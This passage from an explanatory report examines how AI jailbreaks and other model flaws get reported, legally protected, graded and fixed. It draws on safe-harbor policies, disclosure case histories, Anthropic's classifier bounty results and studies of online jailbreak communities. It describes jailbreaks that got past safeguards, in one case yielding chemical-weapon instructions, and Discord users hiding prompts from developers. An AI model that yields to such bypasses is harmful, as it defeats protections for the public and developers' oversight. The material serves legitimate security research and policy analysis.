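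The Office did find evidence that account bans hinder research. One research team had left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main study because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. The Office attributed the problem to the companies' control over their own platforms, and quoted Longpre and colleagues' warning that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. That weakens the argument for changing copyright law but strengthens the one for the technical safe harbor.

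Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that denying the proposed exemption for AI security research was not a judgment on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). In the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian of Congress agreed that research on AI security and trustworthiness deserves attention from Congress and regulators.

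Geiger and Chopra welcomed the Office's reasoning because a researcher who receives a legal threat under section 1201 can now cite it. But the reasoning gives less protection than an exemption would, and they think breaking encryption to study an AI system for non-security reasons is probably still illegal. The next round of exemptions is already under way, and supporters of new exemptions must send their first comments by December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

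### Terms of service

Researchers are most likely to get into trouble for breaching the terms they accept when they open an account. Longpre and colleagues found that all the major AI companies they examined had terms prohibiting much of the research that had uncovered jailbreaks. A company can respond by suing or by closing the account, often without explanation or appeal.

Midjourney's terms in December 2023 included an alarming threat to users whose knowing copyright infringement cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". After Southen first reported his results, the company added a warning of legal action against anyone who tried to use its service to violate others' intellectual property rights. The Copyright Office considered that warning vague and noted that it did not single out Southen.

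Breaking these terms is unlikely to lead to prosecution. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the policy also tells prosecutors to turn down most cases in which someone only exceeded what a contract allowed. For many researchers, losing the account is the bigger threat because they need it for the rest of their work, whereas someone who wants to misuse the model can often open another account.

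### What companies have promised since

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if people disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary of the proposal that the Knight First Amendment Institute published with an open letter. Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbors for security research but reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

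By January 2026, the leading developers still kept close control over outside testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI chose members of its testing network from applicants, and that some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy required researchers to test only to find a reportable vulnerability and to do no more than was needed to prove it existed. It also restricted when they could discuss the vulnerability.

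That month, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An adopting company agrees to

- treat good-faith AI research as authorized,
- take no legal action over it,
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it, and
- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

The promise extends to ways around a model's safeguards and to unintended outputs, which an ordinary security safe harbor may not cover. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance before turning to the industry.

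The new promise protects researchers' accounts less than the 2024 proposal would. An exemption from the terms of service might prevent some bans, but HackerOne does not mention appeals or independent review of suspensions. The promise also covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the British shopkeeper with the generous chatbot adopted it, he could not stop the company that built the underlying model from banning a tester.

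HackerOne's announcement does not name any companies that have adopted its AI safe harbor. It ends with a list of customers that includes Anthropic and General Motors, but using HackerOne's platform does not commit a company to the AI safe harbor. According to HackerOne's documentation, new customers get the older safe harbor for security research automatically but have to select the one for AI. Researchers can look for a badge on each company's page.

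### What lawmakers have done since

American states have passed several laws on advanced AI without protecting the people who test it. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills mostly require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None of the ten creates a new offense for researchers or gives them a safe harbor.

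Disclose.io worries that the bills could make it harder for researchers to use AI models to test other systems. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to do the test. The bills concern disasters, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and ordinary testing causes far less harm. But a developer cannot tell in advance which request will lead to a disaster, so it may restrict a whole type of request. The bills do not require this, and Disclose.io presents it as an inference.

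A Michigan bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention whether the person had permission. Connecticut's law is better because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization. An authorized test is not an attack under that law, although a developer may still treat it as misuse.

### Four people who find the same flaw

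Suppose four people discover how to talk a shop's chatbot into issuing a $50 discount code. Alice gets a code, does not use it and emails the shop. Ben posts the trick online that evening. Chloe uses a code on something she wanted to buy, keeps the $50 saving and then tells the shop how she did it. Dan sells the instructions to other shoppers. Where a scheme is private, the table assumes the shop has adopted it.

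| Scheme | Alice reports | Ben publishes | Chloe keeps $50 and reports | Dan sells the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Protected | Unclear | Probably not | Not protected |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Protected | Only if he reports first and waits | Probably not | Not protected |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Protected | Probably not | Probably not | Not protected |
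| Letting exploiters keep their gains | No gain to keep | No gain to keep | Keeps the $50 | Depends on the rules |

Safe harbors exist to protect people like Alice. Her only risk under the Justice Department's policy is that a prosecutor might not consider an overly generous chatbot a security problem.

Ben's position depends on what he posts and why. The Justice Department's definition does not require a researcher to tell the developer first, so a public warning that leaves out the method might qualify. Instructions for getting discounts would be hard to defend as an attempt to avoid harm. Ben would lose the protection that Longpre and colleagues propose because he didn't give the shop time to fix the flaw. Under its safe harbor, HackerOne likewise expects researchers to disclose flaws to the affected organization.

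Dan gets no protection because his customers use the flaw at the shop's expense. Selling the same information to the shop through a bug bounty would have made him a researcher. Threatening to publish it unless the shop paid him would have been extortion, which HackerOne explicitly excludes from good faith.

Chloe is the hardest case. The definition of good faith covers people who act "solely" to test for or correct a flaw, and she also wanted a cheaper purchase. She could have argued that she needed to place an order to prove that the checkout accepted the code, but then she would have had to give back the $50. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they try it. Chloe could hardly do that without revealing the flaw, and people who stumble on a discount don't usually read a disclosure policy before using it.

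Yet Chloe's report helped the shop, which lost $50 and learned of the flaw the same day when it could have lost money for a month. If she has no protection, reporting the flaw means confessing that she exploited it, so her safest choice is to keep the discount and say nothing. A developer that strictly protects researchers but not exploiters may therefore receive fewer reports from people who have already exploited a flaw.

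One solution would be to protect people who report promptly and return what they took, as the crypto industry has tried to protect rescuers who take endangered funds to give them back. A shop could also let Chloe keep small amounts if she reports before it notices the loss. Without that condition, anyone who got caught could claim they were about to report.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

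People who misuse AI can also pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects people based on their conduct, not their job title. Anyone who claims it must be able to show afterward that they followed the rules. Someone who sold the method or never reported the flaw could not show this, so the company could still sue them.

This answer works better for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can take months to weigh evidence, but a developer that sees someone seeking instructions for a weapon has to decide quickly whether to cut off their access. Reviewing bans afterward can also easily let back many people who aren't researchers if they make up most of the appeals. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people appeal and 50 of them are researchers. If reviewers reinstate 90% of the researchers and mistakenly reinstate 5% of the others, they let back 45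 researchers and about 48 other people. If requiring evidence that is hard to fake, such as a flaw report filed before the ban, reduces that error rate to 1%, they let back only about 10 others.

Having universities approve researchers in advance would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would exclude many outsiders, perhaps including the Melbourne lawyer who did best in Gray Swan's contests.

A company that judges good faith on its own has a conflict of interest, because the more a piece of research embarrasses it, the more it would like to call that research malicious. Under HackerOne's rules, the company does not decide alone; if it and a researcher disagree, both should look to common practice in security research. The rules do not name anyone to settle disputes that remain, so a serious one could end up in court, which a company can afford much more easily than most researchers can.

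Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. HackerOne does not let them do so retroactively, and a company that has turned on the AI safe harbor needs HackerOne's help to turn it off. A researcher therefore stays protected for tests she has already done, but a year-long project could lose protection partway through. The Justice Department can revise its charging policy too. Only legislation would give her lasting protection, and security researchers campaigned for years to get the protections they have now.

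Until then, researchers have some leverage, because a developer that withdraws its promise may no longer get advance notice from groups such as Transluce.

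## Whether private channels accept AI flaws and get them fixed

Bounties and safe harbors bring in reports, but a report reduces harm only if the developer accepts it and can repair the flaw. Many AI companies have not decided whether they want reports of jailbreaks or false answers, and those that want them may be unable to remove the flaw completely.

### What companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. The sample covers model developers, makers of AI apps and sellers of AI development tools. It leaves out businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website, as the British shopkeeper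 did.

Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no public channel for security reports, not even a contact address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% took reports without paying for them. The other 21 companies gave only an email address or something similar. Model developers did best, with 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science platforms.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Two-thirds of these policies contained some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI. The policies that mentioned AI flaws were also about twice as likely to commit the company to a response time.

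A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, although its policy doesn't mention such flaws. But a researcher can't tell from the policy that Cursor would welcome the report.

Where companies did mention AI flaws, Piao and colleagues counted how often they placed each type in or out of scope.

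| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization failures | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but the pattern fits Schneier's argument about externalities. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their systems, their customers' data or their intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept reports of flaws that mostly harm other people.

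Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They write that most incidents concerned content safety, but their figure for discrimination, toxicity and misinformation together is 41%. Only 5% of the companies treated such problems as reportable flaws, so the gap is large either way.

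The database relies on news stories and public submissions, so it probably contains too many embarrassing chatbot answers and too few security holes that companies quietly fixed. The study's data also ended in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, and the policies have changed since then.

### Reasons for refusing a report

Companies gave these reasons for excluding AI flaws: the flaws had no demonstrable impact (eight companies), the model was behaving as expected (seven), the problem could not be reproduced reliably (five), the risk was low (four), and the company could not patch the problem (two).

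"Expected behavior" is a good reason to reject a report if the developer has written down what it expects. The organizers of the OLMo test found they had to do this before they could judge any reports. But "expected" can mean intended or merely predictable. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for weapons instructions can predict that somebody will get around the refusals, though that doesn't make the result acceptable.

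It can be hard to tell how a model was meant to behave, even when everyone has the same evidence. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite safeguards against misuse in hacking. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not check their nationality. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She told *The Atlantic* that it described "the model working as intended", in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), however, explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of stopping the dangerous ones. The researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but they obtained only routine defensive work from within this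 safety margin.

Whether a flaw has a measurable impact depends on whose losses the company measures. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because each one affects only the session of the user who wrote it. That is a fair reason to ignore a jailbreak that produces a rude poem only its author will read, but not one that helps someone defraud strangers, since the harm falls on people outside the session.

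Problems with reproducibility are real, but a developer can handle them by measuring how often the flaw appears. A flaw that works 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 59 independent attempts:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

A developer can run 59 attempts automatically. It could reasonably reject a report that gives no way to repeat the test, but it could not reasonably reject every report of a flaw that appears only sometimes.

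Being unable to fix a flaw is the weakest reason for refusing a report of it, because the developer can still warn users, watch for abuse, or stop the model from handling sensitive data. It may justify not paying a bounty, since the developer could otherwise pay many people for examples of the same unsolved problem. Eight companies in the study took roughly this position, declining to reward AI reports but offering another place to send them.

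### Reports that got no useful answer

In November 2024, independent researcher David Kuszmar discovered a jailbreak in ChatGPT. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred him to the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and the FBI and other US agencies showed no interest. He also tried the news site BleepingComputer, without success. Kuszmar then went to the CERT Coordination Center, which reached OpenAI.

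According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), the center notified OpenAI on December 16 and published on January 30, after exactly the 45 days it has allowed vendors since 2000. By then OpenAI had finally responded to the private report and thanked Kuszmar, and CERT/CC listed the flaw as mitigated. But the repair was incomplete. According to heise online, BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked with a few small changes.

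OpenAI answered the security company Tenable much faster. On December 10, 2024, Tenable asked for a contact, reported a different ChatGPT flaw, and got an acknowledgment (Tenable, 2025). It asked for an update a week later, but OpenAI had still not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory.

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organization MATS, sent a universal jailbreak to the email address that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, gives for reporting problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the jailbroken model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He describes this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), an essay he wrote with Adam Gleave, who runs the research institute FAR.AI.

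These cases show that private reporting can fail at several points. They don't show how often it fails, because people who get a prompt reply and a fix have less reason to write about it.

### Silence as the price of reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that most developers have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks, that existing channels usually require broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers grade the reports themselves. Both look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from the changes they want, but much of what they describe is easy to check.

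They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. When they tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, they could flag a harmful answer but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. A developer that learns of one bad answer this way may block that answer and leave the jailbreak working.

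The confidentiality complaint is partly right. The description of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which accepted applications between April and June, states that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a nondisclosure agreement). This covers a jailbreak's existence as well as how it works. The description mentions no end date and no exception for telling a government or another developer whose model has the same flaw. But it is only a summary, and the agreement participants sign could contain either, so the clause alone does not prove that they must stay silent permanently.

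Anthropic's terms are clearer about disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them as forbidding participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm if it became public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers immediately. This would protect the public about as well as the present terms do, while making it harder for a developer to leave a flaw unfixed without anyone noticing. Coordinated disclosure depends on the threat of publication, which researchers can no longer make once they have signed away the right to publish.

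A report's grade determines both the payment and the urgency of the repair. A developer that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may prefer not to acknowledge reports because a written record could help someone sue them. This motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence toward Barton-Cooper.

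Since the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools,
- how many different tasks it works on,
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and
- how easily an attacker could find it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but cannot lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. The same finding can therefore become less serious over time as other tools gain the same abilities.

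A public scale lets outsiders dispute a grade, which they couldn't do when the criteria were secret. Anthropic still chooses the scores, and the first score leaves plenty of room for judgment. The company also opened an unpaid program for reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The two would like the same terms for reports of biological and chemical jailbreaks.

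### A clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse between researchers and developers. It would check who was submitting each report, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the jailbreak before the researcher could publish. Developers would also fund the bounties, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

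Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) introduced a proposal from 34 researchers for standard flaw reports and shared infrastructure to coordinate them. Part of the proposal now exists as FLARE-AI, a common reporting form. Longpre and colleagues audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that organizations receiving reports rarely pass them on to others who need them. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to every organization that needs it. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release in July, it could deliver reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to take part.

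One of its routes sends reports to CERT/CC. Experts there will review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

CERT/CC has already handled a case of this kind, in which Kuszmar and another researcher, Jacob Liddle, each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the center notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25. This was far easier for the researchers than finding the right person at each of the seven companies.

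Of the seven companies' entries, only DeepSeek's contains a statement. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six. It reported in its summary that various companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but did not identify them or give dates. A clearinghouse can get a report to the right people and set a deadline, but it cannot make a developer repair anything. It would also hold dangerous jailbreaks that worked on current models, which attackers would want to steal.

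### Patching a program and repairing a model

When a conventional program has a security hole, engineers can usually find and change the code responsible, then repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no single line of code makes a jailbreak work. The developer can train the model further on examples of requests it should refuse, but a differently worded request may still succeed. The extra training can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

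Another option is to leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognize dangerous material, to check what users write and what the model answers. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model. Classifiers still miss some jailbreaks and block some innocent users, and a stricter setting reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

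A business can often limit the damage with ordinary software instead, as the British shop's checkout did when it rejected the chatbot's coupon code. Such limits work well for agents that handle money or data, but do little against jailbreaks that make a model produce harmful text.

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report shows that a developer can quickly repair a specific jailbreak when it has to. Within about two and a half weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company concedes that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Its newest model was unavailable to every customer until the government was satisfied, so few other repairs will get as much effort.

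Blocking 99% of attempts also gives limited protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But a long series of blocked requests is easy to spot, and Anthropic says the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Google is more pessimistic about jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

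### Anthropic's classifier tests

The most detailed public evidence on this disagreement comes from Anthropic, which has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack its classifiers and then redesigned the classifiers. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first two rounds.

In the first, during 2024, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. The reward was up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so it was not yet a practical fix.

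Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and refused less often. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

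The two results are hard to compare. The second group had fewer questions to answer. It also had an automated grader that showed immediately whether an answer was good enough, and a real attacker would not have that grader. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the February test measured how long a fixed defense lasts against a determined crowd. In normal use, Anthropic could have responded to what people were trying.

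Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further attacks exposed two general weaknesses in Anthropic's design, which evaluated the user's input and the model's output separately. The researchers replaced this with a classifier that evaluates the two together. To reduce computation, they later added a lightweight first check on all traffic, which sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text.

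Hunters tried to get each version to answer eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Number that worked on all eight questions | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
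| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Input and output read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new filter refuses fewer harmless requests. The refusal rate was 0.05% in a month of real traffic, down 87% from the original system. A developer is more likely to keep a fix like this switched on if it rarely annoys customers.

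The evidence on safety is weaker. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty's rules along the way, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. The final version received about 1,700 hours of attacks, less than half as many as the February demonstration.

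A zero in the table also doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Developers worry most about people with those skills.

Still, the tests are good evidence against the claim that reporting jailbreaks is pointless because nobody can fix them. Anthropic used what it learned from the weaknesses attackers found to block whole types of attack, with less burden on users than before. The redesign took much longer than the emergency repair to Fable 5, with about ten months between the public demonstration and the trial of the final version on real traffic in December 2025. Getting past the filters can also weaken the model's performance. Under two of the jailbreaks that beat the older design, its score on a difficult science test fell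 from 74% to 49% and 32%.

### How often companies repair reported flaws

Anthropic tested its own defenses and chose what to publish. Independent figures on how many reported AI flaws companies fix, and how quickly, would be much more useful, but none seem to be available. Piao and colleagues studied what companies promise, and they list the effect of those promises on repairs as a question for future research.

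0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI flaws, tests its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model and has published some results. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum. The fall from 130 to 91 suggests that some old jailbreaks stop working as new models come out. Private reports may not be the reason, since Anthropic could have learned of the same jailbreaks from social media or its own tests.

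Cobalt, a penetration testing company that clients hire to attack their systems, found a much lower repair rate. French reports in *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* that Cobalt's clients resolved about 21% of serious flaws in generative AI, compared with more than 75% of those in APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Cobalt sells these tests, and its clients are not a random sample of businesses. But the clients had paid to find the flaws and presumably wanted to fix them, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Some, like the British shopkeeper, may have been unable to retrain the model.

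## What jailbreak communities find and how much they reveal

A developer that offers no channel for reporting jailbreaks can still read about them online. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have swapped jailbreaks on Reddit, Twitter (now X) and Discord, a chat service whose communities people join through an invitation link. Developers don't have to pay these people or promise them anything. How useful these people are to developers depends on their motives and how much they keep to themselves.

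### Why people do it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees' workplaces ranged from Microsoft to a cannabis farm.

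Most of the jailbreakers in the study worked in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and typically spent 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attempt. Many were also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see how quickly the models broke down against a clever opponent. Others enjoyed the attention, including one whose post reached about 100,000 people. Another told the researchers, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

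Most of these motives encourage people to share their jailbreaks, because nobody can build a reputation on a jailbreak that others never see. The interviewees borrowed freely from each other and were careful to give credit. Only one recalled being criticized for publishing jailbreaks, and only once. But Inie and colleagues chose people who already shared their results in public, so they probably missed those who quietly used jailbreaks or sold access to jailbroken models.

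Many ordinary users also try to get past refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least once a week. A chatbot had refused a request from 351 of them, and 231 had tried to get the answer anyway. They gave three reasons about equally often: testing the chatbot's limits, entertainment, and wanting the information. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. The researchers offered these three reasons as choices, so the survey provides little evidence about money or status as motives.

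Some people mainly want a model without restrictions. 404 Media described software that lets people use commercial models for erotic role-play. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses 609 prompts based on chats that users had posted on a Korean forum. Some users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, and others tried to start sexual conversations. People who want to keep using a jailbreak have more reason to hide it from the developer than people who want to show it off, though these Korean users still posted their own chats.

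### What people shared in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed record of the early jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels and checked samples by hand. This gave them 1,405 jailbreak prompts: 425 from Reddit, 469 from Discord, 509 from the websites and two from the datasets.

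A small group of users posted many of the jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and shared about nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its jailbreaks to newer models.

Most visitors to these forums only read. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reports that a Reddit forum about jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude had 37,000 weekly visitors and 148 weekly contributions, or one contribution for every 250 visitors.

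Shen and colleagues also traced how jailbreaks spread, by sorting the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. Most families were small, shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, so a developer that watched only the websites would have seen them about three weeks late. From September 2023, however, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, and some families started there.

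To see how long the jailbreaks kept working, the researchers tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from smaller ones on three versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. They asked questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. The table gives the share of questions the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
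|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The early averages overstate the effect of jailbreaking, because the March version answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. It answered questions about politics, law and money especially often. On questions about illegal activity, the prompts from the large families made a bigger difference, raising the share answered from 5% to 52%.

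The most widespread family of jailbreak prompts first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023. The June version of OpenAI's model was barely better at resisting the large families, and most of their prompts kept working until the November version, about ten months after that first post. Publicity alone evidently did not get this flaw fixed quickly, although OpenAI may have had other defenses in ChatGPT that the researchers did not test.

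The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized jailbreak attempts. Some of the prompts worked again after small changes in wording. OpenAI could have learned about these prompts from the public posts, but it could also have found them in its own logs.

### Keeping a jailbreak quiet

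In the stock market models, a lone finder keeps a secret and rivals expose it. The clearest sign of secrecy in the 2023 data is a family of jailbreaks that started on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments in which users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

These users had the same motive as the insider in Kyle's model, but they were a group. Unlike rival traders, jailbreakers can all use the same secret without using it up, as long as the developer doesn't notice. They therefore lose little by sharing it with people they trust, though each extra person makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each member has an independent 1% chance per month of passing the prompt to outsiders. The chance that it stays private is

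0.99^(members × months)

After four months, a group of ten has a 67% chance of having kept its secret, and a group of 100 has a 2% chance. A jailbreak shared on a large server is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long, even if nearly everyone cooperates.

Rivalry between jailbreakers seems to bring flaws into the open, as the trading models predict, but for a different reason. Rival traders expose a secret by acting on it, whereas jailbreakers who compete for attention publish it on purpose because the credit goes to whoever posts first. They also have a reason to publish a flaw that nobody else has found. The models predict silence in that case, and that prediction fits people who want to keep using a jailbreak or make money from it.

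The tests on GPT-3.5 offer a little support for the idea that secrecy helps jailbreaks keep working. Three of the 129 prompts from small families still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, and two of those came from Discord. None of the 55 prompts from large families worked more than 48% of the time. We would expect this pattern if widely shared jailbreaks get fixed first. But three prompts are very few, and the researchers tested more than twice as many from small families, so they had more chances to find one that still worked there. A prompt can also stay obscure without anyone trying to hide it.

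Discord was still an important source of jailbreaks in 2025. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 flaws from online communities between January and May that year, and 42.9% of them appeared first on Discord. The researchers tested them on nine commercial models and found low success rates. Developers may have already blocked many of these jailbreaks, or many may never have worked well.

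None of these studies can measure how much jailbreakers hide. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory, so OpenAI's staff could have joined them too. The data would not include a jailbreak that five friends kept in a private chat. The published figures would be the same even if there were ten such jailbreaks for every one posted.

The British survey suggests that little of what users try reaches the forums. Of the 906 people surveyed, 231 had tried to get past a refusal, while a year of collecting from 14 online sources found only 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak. But most of the 231 were probably rephrasing a single request rather than hiding a method that others could reuse.

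Developers could measure secrecy much better by searching their old logs for the first use of a known jailbreak and comparing that date with the first public post about it. The gap would show how long people had been using the jailbreak privately. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

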